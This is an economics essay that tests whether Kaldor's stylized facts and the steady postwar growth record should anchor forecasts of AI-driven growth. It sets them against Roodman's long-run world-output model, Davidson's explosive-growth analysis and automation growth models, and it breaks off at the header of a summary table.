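# Kaldor's stylized facts as a baseline for forecasts of AI-driven growth

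## What did Kaldor observe, and how well has it held?

The Kaldor facts are a short list of regularities in the growth of industrial economies. The Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor published a first version in a 1957 article, "A Model of Economic Growth", and a longer one in a 1961 book chapter, "Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth". By his account, output per worker grows at a steady rate, the stock of machines and buildings grows about as fast as output, and workers and owners of capital divide the income in roughly constant shares. Growth theorists later built models that reproduce this pattern, and forecasters now also use it as a baseline for AI-driven growth. Some researchers expect AI to make economies grow ten times faster than they do today. A common reply is to ask why growth would change when output per person in rich countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years.

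Growth of 2% a year doubles income in 35 years and multiplies it by almost twenty in 150 years. Electrification and the computer both arrived during those 150 years, but according to this argument, neither caused a large, lasting change in the growth rate.

The argument is an outside view, meaning a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. Those cases, called the reference class, supply the base rate, and here they are the earlier decades of growth in rich countries. An inside view starts from the details of the present case, such as which tasks AI systems can do and how quickly they get cheaper. The reliability of an outside view depends on the choice of reference class and on how regular the record within it is, and Kaldor's list bears on that regularity.

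### The two lists and their variants

Krämer (2010), in *The alleged stability of the labour share of income in macroeconomic theories*, sets out the three entries on Kaldor's 1957 list. The shares of wages and profits in income are constant in the long run. Capital per worker and output per worker grow at almost the same rate, so the capital-output ratio (the value of capital divided by a year's output) is constant too. The rate of profit is therefore also constant. Kaldor called these "remarkable historical constancies" in 1957, though later summaries often attribute the phrase to his 1961 chapter.

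The 1961 list is the one that most people cite, and it has six entries:

1. Total production and output per worker grow at a steady trend rate, and nobody has recorded a tendency for productivity growth to fall.
2. Capital per worker keeps rising.
3. The rate of profit on capital is steady, at least in developed capitalist countries, and well above the yield on government bonds.
4. The capital-output ratio has no clear long-term trend, once one allows for how fully firms use their capacity.
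5. The share of profits in income moves with the share of investment in output. Where the investment share is constant, the shares of profits and wages are steady too.
6. Productivity growth differs appreciably between countries, with a range of 2% to 5% a year among the fast growers.

Lists of Kaldor's facts differ mostly in their last item. *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) keeps all six. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) drops the differences between countries, as many economists do. Other lists end with rising wages, which Kaldor treated as a consequence of his fifth fact, because real wages must rise in proportion to productivity if the labor share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers) is steady. When recent writers on AI refer to Kaldor's facts, they often mean only steady growth per person and a stable labor share.

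Textbook versions of Kaldor's fifth fact, that income shares are steady, omit a condition. In 1961 Kaldor tied steady shares to a steady rate of investment, and he expected profits to be a larger share of income where investment was a larger share of output. An investment boom that raised the profit share would therefore contradict the textbook version but be consistent with Kaldor's own.

Kaldor called the facts "stylized" because recorded facts are always "subject to numerous snags and qualifications". He argued that a theorist should be free to start from broad tendencies, ignore individual detail, and look for a hypothesis that explains those tendencies, without vouching for their historical accuracy. He expected constancy only in averages over longer periods, since growth and income shares fluctuate with the business cycle.

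Kaldor (1956) complained that marginalist theories, which explain wages and profits by what an extra unit of labor or capital adds to output, treat distribution as just one aspect of pricing and yield no model of the whole economy. In the 1961 chapter, Kaldor added an empirical objection. If each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, the rate of profit should fall as capital accumulates, but it had not fallen. Kaldor concluded that neoclassical theory could not plausibly explain any of his facts. The profession came to the opposite conclusion, and Jones and Romer count the first five facts among the successes of the neoclassical growth model. Smith (2019), in *The Great Ratios in economics*, calls this outcome ironic.

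### How the facts hang together

Growth accounting divides the growth of output into a part due to more capital, a part due to more labor, and a residual. In the common Cobb-Douglas form, output is Y = A × K^θ × L^(1−θ), where K is capital, L is labor, θ is the capital share and A stands for technology. Per worker, this gives:

growth of output per worker = growth of A + θ × growth of capital per worker

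Herrendorf and colleagues report that between 1947 and 2017 US output per worker grew by 1.8% a year and capital per worker by 1.4%, with a labor share of 0.68. Capital's share is therefore 0.32, so capital accounts for 0.32 × 1.4, or about 0.45 percentage points, of the annual growth in output per worker. The other 1.35 points, three quarters of the total, are the residual, which includes technology, better skills and anything else not measured by capital and the number of workers.

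The capital-output ratio comes from a simpler piece of bookkeeping. Next year's capital is this year's capital, less depreciation, plus investment. For capital to grow at the rate g while a fraction δ of it wears out each year, investment has to equal (g + δ) × K. If the economy saves and invests a fraction s of its output, then:

K/Y = s / (g + δ)

If an economy saves 24% of its output, grows 3% a year and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year, its capital-output ratio is 0.24/(0.03 + 0.05) = 3. If owners of capital receive one third of output, each dollar of capital earns (1/3)/3, or one ninth of a dollar, a year. That is a gross return of about 11%, or 6% after depreciation. The postwar US averages are very close: a capital-output ratio of 2.89, a labor share of 0.68 and a gross return of 11.1%.

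If the saving rate, the growth rate and the capital share stay constant, so does everything else on the list. Economists call this balanced growth, a path on which output and capital grow at the same constant rate and income shares do not change. Because the facts depend on one another, the list contains less evidence than its length suggests. For example, any two of the return on capital, the capital-output ratio and the capital share determine the third.

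If growth in the example rises from 3% to 30% while saving and depreciation stay the same, the capital-output ratio falls from 3 to 0.24/0.35, or about 0.7. If the capital share also stays at one third, the gross return rises to almost 50%. To hold the ratio at 3, the economy would have to invest 105% of its output, which is impossible. A forecast of growth ten times faster therefore implies that the capital-output ratio will fall sharply.

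### What Kaldor had to go on

Kaldor had little evidence by present standards. Krämer traces both of his lists mainly to one article of the early 1950s, in which E. H. Phelps Brown and Bernard Weber estimated capital and incomes in the United Kingdom from 1870. By their estimates, earnings were 55% of home-produced national income from 1870 to 1914, rose eleven points to 66% by 1924, and stayed there until 1938.

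The underlying data were rough. Simon Kuznets, a founder of national income accounting, thought interwar estimates of national income could be off by up to 20%. The early studies also barely adjusted for the decline in self-employment. When a farmer gives up the farm and takes a job, the wage share rises even though no worker is better paid. If the wage share stayed constant over decades of such moves, the average employee's pay must have fallen relative to average income per worker.

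In the same year as Kaldor's chapter, Lawrence Klein and Richard Kosobud published a more formal test, fitting trends to the favorite ratios of economics using US data for 1900 to 1953. As Smith recounts, they found significant trends in all but two, the wage share and the labor force participation rate. The capital-output ratio therefore had a significant trend. Smith does not consider this decisive, because fitting a straight line to a slow-moving series makes trends look more certain than they are, and the sample included two world wars. Theorists adopted Kaldor's list anyway. Robert Solow, whose growth model came to embody it, agreed that the facts were stylized but thought "it is possible to question whether they are facts".

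Krämer concludes that the case for a constant labor share is weak, but concedes that no test can settle how much movement "relative stability" allows. Smith plots the British wage share from 1760 to 2016 on an axis running from 55% to 75%, and leaves readers to judge whether it is stable. Drift within that range is serious for anyone forecasting wages, but it has little bearing on whether output could grow by 30% a year.

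### The postwar record

Herrendorf and colleagues tested the facts on US and British data from the late 1940s to 2017. They judge that constant trends are still a reasonable first description of most of the series. The growth rates, however, are not very constant:

| Annual growth per worker (%) | 1947–2017 | 1947–67 | 1967–87 | 1987–2007 | 2007–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
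| UK output | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| US capital | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Output per worker doubles in 26 years at 2.7% annual growth and in 63 years at 1.1%. The last column covers only ten years and includes the Great Recession, but the US slowdown began long before 2007. Kaldor's remark that nobody had recorded a falling rate of productivity growth no longer holds. Extrapolating from the most recent decades alone would give a forecast of less than 2% a year.

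Some of the slowdown may come from the way statisticians add up output. In the model that Herrendorf and colleagues use, productivity in making investment goods rises at a constant rate, while productivity in making consumption goods rises more and more slowly because households shift their spending from goods to services. Output measured in units of investment goods grows steadily. National accountants instead use a chained index, which combines each period's prices with those of the period before, and by that index the same economy's growth slows. The model shows that a slowdown is compatible with a form of balanced growth, but it does not establish that this is what happened after 1970.

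Prices matter for the capital-output ratio too. In current dollars the US ratio shows no trend, but in the table real capital per worker grew 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than real output per worker, a gap that reaches about a quarter over seventy years. Herrendorf and colleagues prefer the ratio in current prices because the ratio of two chained quantities is hard to interpret. That is a good reason, but it means the ratio's steadiness partly reflects changes in the price of capital. The effect of prices is clearer in Britain, where the ratio rose after the war, leveled off, and has risen again since 1990, mainly because houses became more expensive.

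The US labor share fluctuated without a trend before 1990 and has declined since. The British share fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then returned to about two thirds.

Estimates of how far labor's share has fallen in the United States depend on how the income of the self-employed is divided, a problem as old as the statistics. A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and the accounts do not separate them. Gollin notes that such mixed income made up about a quarter of national income in the 1920s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline measure of labor's share averaged 63% from 1947 to 2000 and 57.2% from 2010 to early 2017, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed a third of the apparent fall to the bureau's method of splitting self-employment income, and put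 the corrected fall at a little over four points. Researchers writing in the bureau's journal have disputed this. An alternative measure based on all domestic income shows a fall of three points.

Even so, the decline is probably real. Herrendorf and colleagues still find it when they measure the labor share within corporations, where self-employment does not arise. They also report that their conclusions do not depend on counting software and other intellectual property as capital. The decline extends beyond the United States, with the share around 2014 below its pre-2000 average in 95 of 130 countries. Grossman and Oberfield put the U.S. share at a low of about 56% in 2013 and at about 58% in 2020. They find that the cause of the decline is much less clear, because the published explanations, taken together, would account for it many times over.

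### A small reference class

Herrendorf and colleagues chose the United States and Britain because neither went through a long recovery from wartime destruction, and they name Australia, Canada and New Zealand as other candidates. They set aside France, Germany, Italy and Japan, which grew fast after the war by catching up. This is sensible for a test of balanced growth, since catch-up growth is weak evidence about an economy at the leading edge of productivity. But it leaves a reference class of about five English-speaking countries, which are hardly independent cases because they trade with one another, use the same technologies and went through the same wars.

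Within that class, the regularity is only approximate. Over the twenty-year periods in the table, growth per worker ranged from 1.4% to 2.8%, so another halving or doubling would not be very surprising, but growth of 20% or 30% would be far outside the record. The record is also short, since Kaldor's main source began in 1870 and the careful tests use data starting in 1947. Jones and Romer proposed a new list of facts for growth theory, centered on ideas, institutions, population and human capital. One is that growth in both population and output per person has accelerated over thousands of years, from virtually zero to the rates of the last century.

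## Which stretch of history should set the baseline?

The acceleration that Jones and Romer put on their list is easiest to see in gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services that the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put together a GWP series that starts in 10,000 BCE. His figures, in dollars of constant value, imply these average rates:

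| Period | Growth of GWP (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04 | 1,800 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04 | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 420 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31 | 220 |
| 1820–70 | 0.84 | 82 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 33 |
| 1913–50 | 1.8 | 39 |
| 1950–73 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4 | 21 |

World output grew about fifty times faster in the late nineteenth century than in the first millennium. Economists call growth superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time, as it did here. The growth rate stopped rising in the 1970s.

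This series measures GWP, while the steady record since 1870 is of output per person in the United States, which serves as a proxy for the frontier of productivity. GWP also grows when population grows and when poorer countries catch up. Of its 3.4% annual growth since 1973, population growth accounts for about 1.5 percentage points and growth in average income for 1.9. Before 1800, nearly all growth in world output came from population growth.

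### Two outside views

In most arguments about AI and growth, the outside view comes from the steady record and the inside view from claims about what AI can do. Roodman uses the terms the other way round. His inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He reasons that population growth is slowing, that US output per person has grown by 1.7% a year since 1820 and may well continue to, and that faster growth elsewhere is catch-up that will end, as it did in Japan. His outside view uses the whole series since 10,000 BCE to estimate how growth has changed as output has risen.

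Both uses of "outside view" are defensible. Extrapolating 150 years of US growth relies on a record of past cases, but the choices to start in 1870, count only the richest country and set catch-up growth aside already depend on beliefs about how growth works. Using the long series also requires a belief, that one process links early farmers to industrial economies. Calling a forecast an "outside view" therefore doesn't settle which record is the right reference class. Roodman claims only that comparing his outside view with the other one may teach us something, not that his should override it.

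Roodman does not argue from Kaldor's list. His references include Kaldor's name because it is in the title of Jones and Romer's article. His series has no figures for capital or the labor share, so it is relevant only to Kaldor's claim of steady growth.

### Roodman's model

Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, finished the paper in June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. At the center of his model is one equation:

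g = s·y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant. If B is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

The economic reasoning is that a larger economy can put more into finding new ideas, and that an idea does not run out when more people use it. Two farmers can use the same planting method at the same time, while they would have to take turns with a single plow.

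The full model adds depreciation and a random shock at every instant, so a plague can delay growth or an early invention can hasten it. Roodman fitted it to 35 observations between 10,000 BCE and 2019, choosing the parameters that make each observation most likely given the one before. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and his test decisively rejects constant growth. When he simulated 10,000 histories from the same starting point, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

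A version without shocks or depreciation shows where that date comes from. The arithmetic is an illustration and does not appear in Roodman's paper. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Since g grows at the rate B·g, its inverse, 1/g, falls by B every year and reaches zero after:

time left = 1/(B·g)

Growth in 2019 would have to be 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, for output to become infinite 28 years later, in 2047. Actual growth was about half that, at about 3%. At that rate, output would become infinite after 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, in 2080.

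The estimate is also sensitive to the data. Across Roodman's four versions of the GWP series, the median date runs from 2041 to 2073. The same model gives 2175 when he fits it to world population and 2028 when he fits it to income per person, although it fits that last series poorly. When he ended his preferred series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moved it to 2047, as one would expect if the model overstates recent growth.

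Roodman treats a prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model has left the range in which it works, for example because a factor that was safe to ignore has begun to matter. When he let economic activity use up natural resources in one simulation, the explosion turned into a collapse. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a companion essay for general readers, Roodman (2020) names AI as the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, but he draws the broader lesson that growth is unstable and could lead to either explosion or collapse.

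### Davidson's three stories

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, examined how far to trust such a model in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year and asks whether it could happen by 2100. He sets out three attitudes.

The "standard story" extends the steady 2% growth of frontier income per person. Davidson takes this record from US income data rather than from Kaldor's list, and he includes forecasts of a slowdown or a rise to about 4% in the same story. The "explosive growth story" extends the long series. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and a few hundred years to go from 0.3% to 3%, so a naive extrapolation has it reaching 30% within decades. According to the "ignorance story", nobody fully understands why growth has risen so much in the past, so nobody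 should rule out another rise.

Davidson's main contribution is one explanation for both records. For most of history, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Population was an accumulable input, one that increases when output increases, as capital does through investment. Around 1880 the richer countries went through the demographic transition, in which families had fewer children even as they became wealthier. From then on, extra output made people richer but no longer increased the population. This ended the feedback loop, and growth at the frontier stopped accelerating soon afterwards.

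One objection is that world population has more than quadrupled since 1880, which should have meant more ideas and faster growth. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of the longer work, answers that new ideas become harder to find, so an economy may need an exponentially growing population just to keep growth constant. For growth to accelerate, the population's growth rate must itself increase as output rises. He concedes that the cause of the change is uncertain, and that research may simply have become much harder in the twentieth century.

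If the explanation is right, the choice of baseline depends on whether higher output leads to more labor. It does in the economies the long record describes, but not in those the short record describes. The long record would become relevant again if AI systems could replace workers, because firms could use higher output to build more AI systems.

Davidson also corrected the long extrapolation for its high starting point. He reports that Roodman's model gives a median forecast of 7% growth for 2020, close to the 6.5% from the simple arithmetic, and a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. In his own "growth multiplier" model, growth still tends to rise with output, but it also depends on growth in the previous period, so the forecasts start from the actual rate of recent years. The median date becomes 2082, about 40 years later, and the 80% range widens from 2034–2065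 to 2035–2870. The simple equation gives a similar result, with growth rising from 3% in 2019 to 30% around 2074. Giving less weight to ancient data delays Davidson's median to about 2090.

Davidson bases his probabilities on more than these curves. He puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%, multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then produces explosive growth. The 10% is a lower bound, and his actual estimate for 2100 is about 30%. He also gives at least a 25% chance that growth slows so much that the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

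Economists were much more confident in the standard story. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, experts expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. Davidson has reservations about this evidence. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and the survey did not ask about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. It also showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000. Growth in that century was near 2%, so it is unsurprising that respondents who had just seen those rates gave a similar forecast, and the survey adds little independent support for choosing that century as the baseline.

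### Testing the long series

The ancient figures are very rough. Roodman takes early populations mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they sometimes made numbers up. He sets income per person in 10,000 BCE at $400 a year, a subsistence level, and fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The early part of the series is therefore roughly population multiplied by a constant. On the uncertainty index he uses, the possible error is 100% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in 1 CE and still 25% in 1700.

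Such errors hardly change the forecast. Roodman lowered every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, then raised every figure in the same way, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But because this test moves all the figures in the same direction, it does not show whether growth rose gradually or in one jump, which matters more for the choice of baseline. Davidson thinks the errors are large enough that true growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

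Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Davidson's report, has proposed an alternative in which, as Davidson describes it, growth rates rose in a single slow step between 1500 and 1900, without a long acceleration beforehand. Davidson's check pointed to some acceleration before the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel's longer analysis reached a different conclusion. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter series, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above one half for series that began in 1300 or earlier, but not for those that began in 1600 or later. The forecast therefore holds without most of the ancient data. However, most of the acceleration in a series that begins in 1300 comes from the industrial revolution, and Garfinkel disputes that this was part of a longer trend.

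Most research on very long-run growth also treats the industrial revolution as a one-off change. Davidson describes one example, a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott. In this model, a shortage of land holds the economy back until technology is good enough for firms to switch to methods that need less land, and growth then rises once.

Roodman's results give this view some support, because growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier trend implied. When he fitted his model only to data through 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th.

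The best evidence for a gradual feedback loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer. In 1993 he compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 120. But the regions differed in many ways besides population, and five cases are very few.

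The forecast depends heavily on whether past growth is read as a trend or as a series of steps. Roodman counts two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If such breaks occur randomly at a constant rate, the chance of another between now and 2100 is about 1.5%. That calculation is crude, and anyone who believes in the feedback loop will reject the constant rate. But it uses the same 10,000 years as Roodman's model, which implies that an explosion is almost certain.

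An earlier extrapolation of this kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same type of curve to 2,000 years of world population and projected that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were probably half joking, as Roodman suggests, but the curve had fitted the past well. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after they published, and had halved by 2020. The forecast failed because people began to have fewer children, the same change that Davidson blames for the end of accelerating growth.

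World output has also departed from its own curve, though less sharply. It rose more than fivefold between 1970 and 2019. With B at 0.55, its growth rate should have become about two and a half times as high, but it fell. Davidson notes that this is still consistent with Roodman's model, because the observations since 1990 lie between the 20th and 30th percentiles of its forecasts. He finds the frontier economies harder to reconcile with the model, because their growth has not accelerated for about 120 years even though their output has risen ten- to fifteenfold.

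### Testing the short series

The steady record rests on far better data, but using it to rule out 30% growth means assuming that growth will stay within the range already observed. Davidson points out that this assumption has failed before. Growth of 0.3% a year around 1400 was higher than anything in the earlier record. As of 1800, world output had not grown by even 1% a year in any century, yet growth reached 2% within decades.

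These examples show that the assumption can fail, but not how often, because the dates were chosen for falling just before growth rose. A forecaster who predicted "no great change" for the following hundred years would have been right in most centuries since 10,000 BCE. The historical record is therefore evidence against being nearly certain that growth will stay in its present range, but it does not make a tenfold increase likely in any given century.

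Long pauses in the acceleration of growth have also ended before. Davidson estimates that growth was slower from 200 BCE to 1000 CE than in the previous thousand years, and then it picked up. This precedent is weaker support for explosive growth than it seems, because world output rose by a factor of only 1.7 in those twelve centuries. If growth depends on the size of the economy, the length of a pause is measured by how much output grows during it. By that measure, the pause since 1970 is much longer, because output has risen fivefold, which suggests a lasting change in how growth works rather than bad luck.

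Before considering any theory, Davidson would give some weight to both records, with more on the recent, steady one for the near future and more on the long one for distant dates. That is reasonable for someone with no view about why growth stopped accelerating. But someone who accepts his account of the demographic transition should use the steady record as the baseline for as long as production depends on human workers, however distant the date, and should expect that baseline to fail only if AI can replace them.

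## What keeps growth steady, and what could AI change?

Past steady growth is a good guide to the future only if whatever kept it steady continues. Economists largely agree on why output and capital grow together and why income shares change little, but they agree much less on why the growth rate itself has been constant.

### Why capital and output grow together

An economy that saves a fixed fraction of its output adds more capital as output rises, but it cannot turn savings into more workers. Capital and labor also seem to be gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so an economy that adds only machines soon runs short of people to operate them. The elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. When it is below one, a factor that becomes plentiful loses so much value that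 its share of income falls.

Labor-augmenting technology relieves the shortage of labor because it has the same effect as adding workers. Philip Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, put its growth rate in the developed world at about 2% a year since the industrial revolution. If each worker counts for 2% more every year and capital also grows by 2%, then output grows by 2% under constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output. The ratio of machines to effective workers, the return on capital and the division of income all stay the same. If capital grew faster, each machine would add less output, and a fixed saving rate could no longer sustain that growth in capital.

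Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that balanced growth requires labor-augmenting technical progress. (In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, the different kinds of progress are equivalent.) Daron Acemoglu suggested why progress might take this form. Inventors earn more by making the scarcer input more productive, and labor stays scarce because it does not accumulate as capital does. This account explains most of Kaldor's list, but not the 2% growth rate.

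### Why the growth rate has been constant

Davidson gives about 75% probability to semi-endogenous growth theory as the explanation for the recent steady period. The theory formalizes his point that ideas become harder to find, so that constant growth requires ever more researchers. With R researchers and technology at level A:

growth of technology ∝ R^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is constant when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means:

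growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of R

Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about 1/3 for the US economy, so technology grows about a third as fast as research effort. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow. The theory therefore predicts slower growth later this century without AI, which makes a steady 2% slightly too optimistic as a baseline.

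In other theories, a fixed number of researchers can sustain constant growth, but only if β in the equation above is exactly zero. If β is slightly positive, growth falls toward zero, and if it is slightly negative, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite. Davidson calls this a knife-edge condition and finds that many popular models need one without explaining why it should hold. Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs some such condition. Semi-endogenous theory also needs one, that the population grows at a constant rate, though the twentieth century came close to meeting it. Reviewing these models left Davidson more inclined to see the steady period as a transition than as a permanent state.

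*Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) gives a counterexample, a model in which growth settles at a constant rate for a wide range of parameter values. Research in the model has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate. But higher profits attract new firms with their own products, which spreads research effort more thinly across firms. Entry continues until growth is steady again. *Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto, 2026) extends the idea to increasing, constant and decreasing returns.

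Davidson objects that in Peretto's model the number of firms grows faster than the population, while actual markets have become more concentrated. The model also implies that a ban on new firms would make output infinite in finite time. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds a worse problem in almost all models of this family, in which an economy could produce infinite output almost at once by quickly shrinking its range of products. These implications make the models hard to believe in detail. Some other market force could still hold growth steady, and Davidson slightly raised his estimate of the chance that long-run growth is exponential.

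### Machines that can replace workers

Suppose that a machine can do anything a worker can. Trammell and Korinek's simplest case is:

Y = AK + BL

A is now the yearly output of one unit of capital working alone, and B that of one worker. Capital no longer needs workers, so it no longer has diminishing returns. As K grows and L does not, the labor share, BL/(AK + BL), tends to zero and output approaches AK. The capital-output ratio is then 1/A, so the earlier formula for that ratio, s/(g + δ), gives:

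g = sA − δ

With the 24% saving rate and 5% depreciation of the earlier example, growth of 30% a year needs A = 0.35/0.24, or about 1.46. As before, the capital-output ratio falls from 3 to about 0.69. But owners of capital now receive all the output, so each dollar of capital earns $1.46 a year before depreciation, compared with 11 cents in the original example.

With A at 1.46, machines produce output equal to their own value in about eight months. In the original example, capital takes three years, even with workers' help. If machines working alone also took three years, A would be 1/3 and growth would be 3%, the same as before. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce, or become so.

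Machines would probably become cheaper. Once capital does all the work, inventors gain most by raising A, the output per unit of capital, and the growth rate itself then keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about preferences, people would not cut their saving fast enough to stop this. The acceleration could still be slow. If A started at 1/3 and rose by 2% a year, growth would take about 70 years to reach 30% a year.

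In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a model with no technical progress. At a saving rate of 24%, their formula gives growth above 30% if an AI system that replaces one average worker costs less than about $19,500. They estimate that such a system would cost $15,000, based on hardware prices and a rough figure for the computation done by a human brain. This estimate is only slightly below the threshold, and it assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out the robot bodies that physical work would need.

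Firms would start buying such machines at far higher prices. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, a robot that replaces a worker becomes profitable when capital per worker exceeds α/(1 − α) times the robot's cost, where α is the capital share. If α is one third, the robot is profitable at any price below twice the capital per worker. US capital per worker is about $420,000 on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, so the limit is roughly $850,000. Machines that expensive would change growth little at first. But the limit rises as the economy grows, so ordinary growth would eventually make full automation profitable even if robots never got cheaper.

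Land and other natural resources could slow growth after automation. They receive less than 5% of income today. Let a be the share of income that goes to accumulable inputs, and let g_A be the growth of general technology. In the long run the accumulable inputs grow as fast as output, so g = g_A + a·g, or:

g = g_A/(1 − a)

Before automation, capital is the only input that accumulates, so a, the share of income going to inputs that accumulate, is about 1/3. Technology growth of 1% a year then raises output per worker by 1.5% a year. After automation, every input except land accumulates. If a is 0.95, the same technology growth produces output growth of 20% a year.

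That 20% is a long-run rate, and the economy might approach it very slowly. With the example's saving and depreciation rates and an initial capital-output ratio of 3, growth would rise to about 3.9% at once but take more than 80 years to reach 10%. It would rise faster if AI also made capital much more productive. But if land and machines are gross complements, land eventually caps output. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is close, since people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the earth's surface.

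In one exception, growth rises while the labor share holds steady. Suppose machines can build machines without help, but consumer goods still need workers, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in producing those goods is exactly one. If capital grows by 30% a year and receives a third of the income from consumer goods, consumption grows by 10% a year and workers keep the other two thirds of that income. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires that exact elasticity. If the elasticity is lower, labor limits consumption growth, and if it is higher, the labor share falls to zero.

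Wages can rise even as labor's share of income vanishes. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly because each worker has an enormous amount of capital to work with. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages may stagnate, and they can fall if land is scarce.

### Machines that do research

AI might take over research well before it takes over production. If production still needs workers, output is roughly proportional to technology times the workforce, and the capital stock grows with output. Putting capital in place of researchers in the semi-endogenous equation gives, for a fixed workforce:

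growth of technology ∝ A^(λ − β)

When research is automated, better technology funds more research, but ideas still get harder to find. Growth explodes only if λ/β is above one, and Bloom and co-authors estimate it at 1/3. At that value, automating research alone cannot sustain even exponential growth if the population is constant. If the population grows by 1% a year, automation raises long-run technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

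The economy could still grow very fast for a time before it settled at that rate. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has been doubling every ten months. A surge in research might also lead to machines that can take over production. If both research and production are automated, growth explodes whenever λ/β exceeds 1 − a, the share of land. With λ/β at 1/3 and land's share at 0.05, growth could exceed the 20% in the land example, which assumes that technology keeps improving by only 1% a year.

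The parameters may also differ for AI research. Trammell and Korinek report that the efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving them, which suggests a λ/β of about 5. The ratio also seems to exceed one for software, because the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved every year while the number of AI researchers has grown more slowly. These estimates leave out help from other fields, so they are probably too high.

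Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network in which progress in one field raises productivity in others. Automation strengthens two feedback loops. Better software speeds up research in every field, including software, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither loop would be enough alone. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. The important result is that a field that is a small part of the economy could set off the acceleration. The date, like Roodman's 2047, is not a literal forecast.

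The simulation depends on how much research can run in parallel. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that standard models let progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. If methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the supply of virtual researchers grows, the usual prediction of explosive growth still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion comes later or not at all. Nobody has good estimates of how these rates compare, so the high figures for software aren't enough to show whether or when growth would explode.

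Market incentives could also limit AI's effect on growth. In many models related to Peretto's, inventors invest only if they expect to profit before the next invention replaces theirs. Faster research shortens the time they have to profit, so automating research may not raise growth at all.

The table shows what happens to three of Kaldor's facts in each case, with the capital-output ratio in current prices.

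| What machines take over | Growth per person | Labor share | Capital-output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
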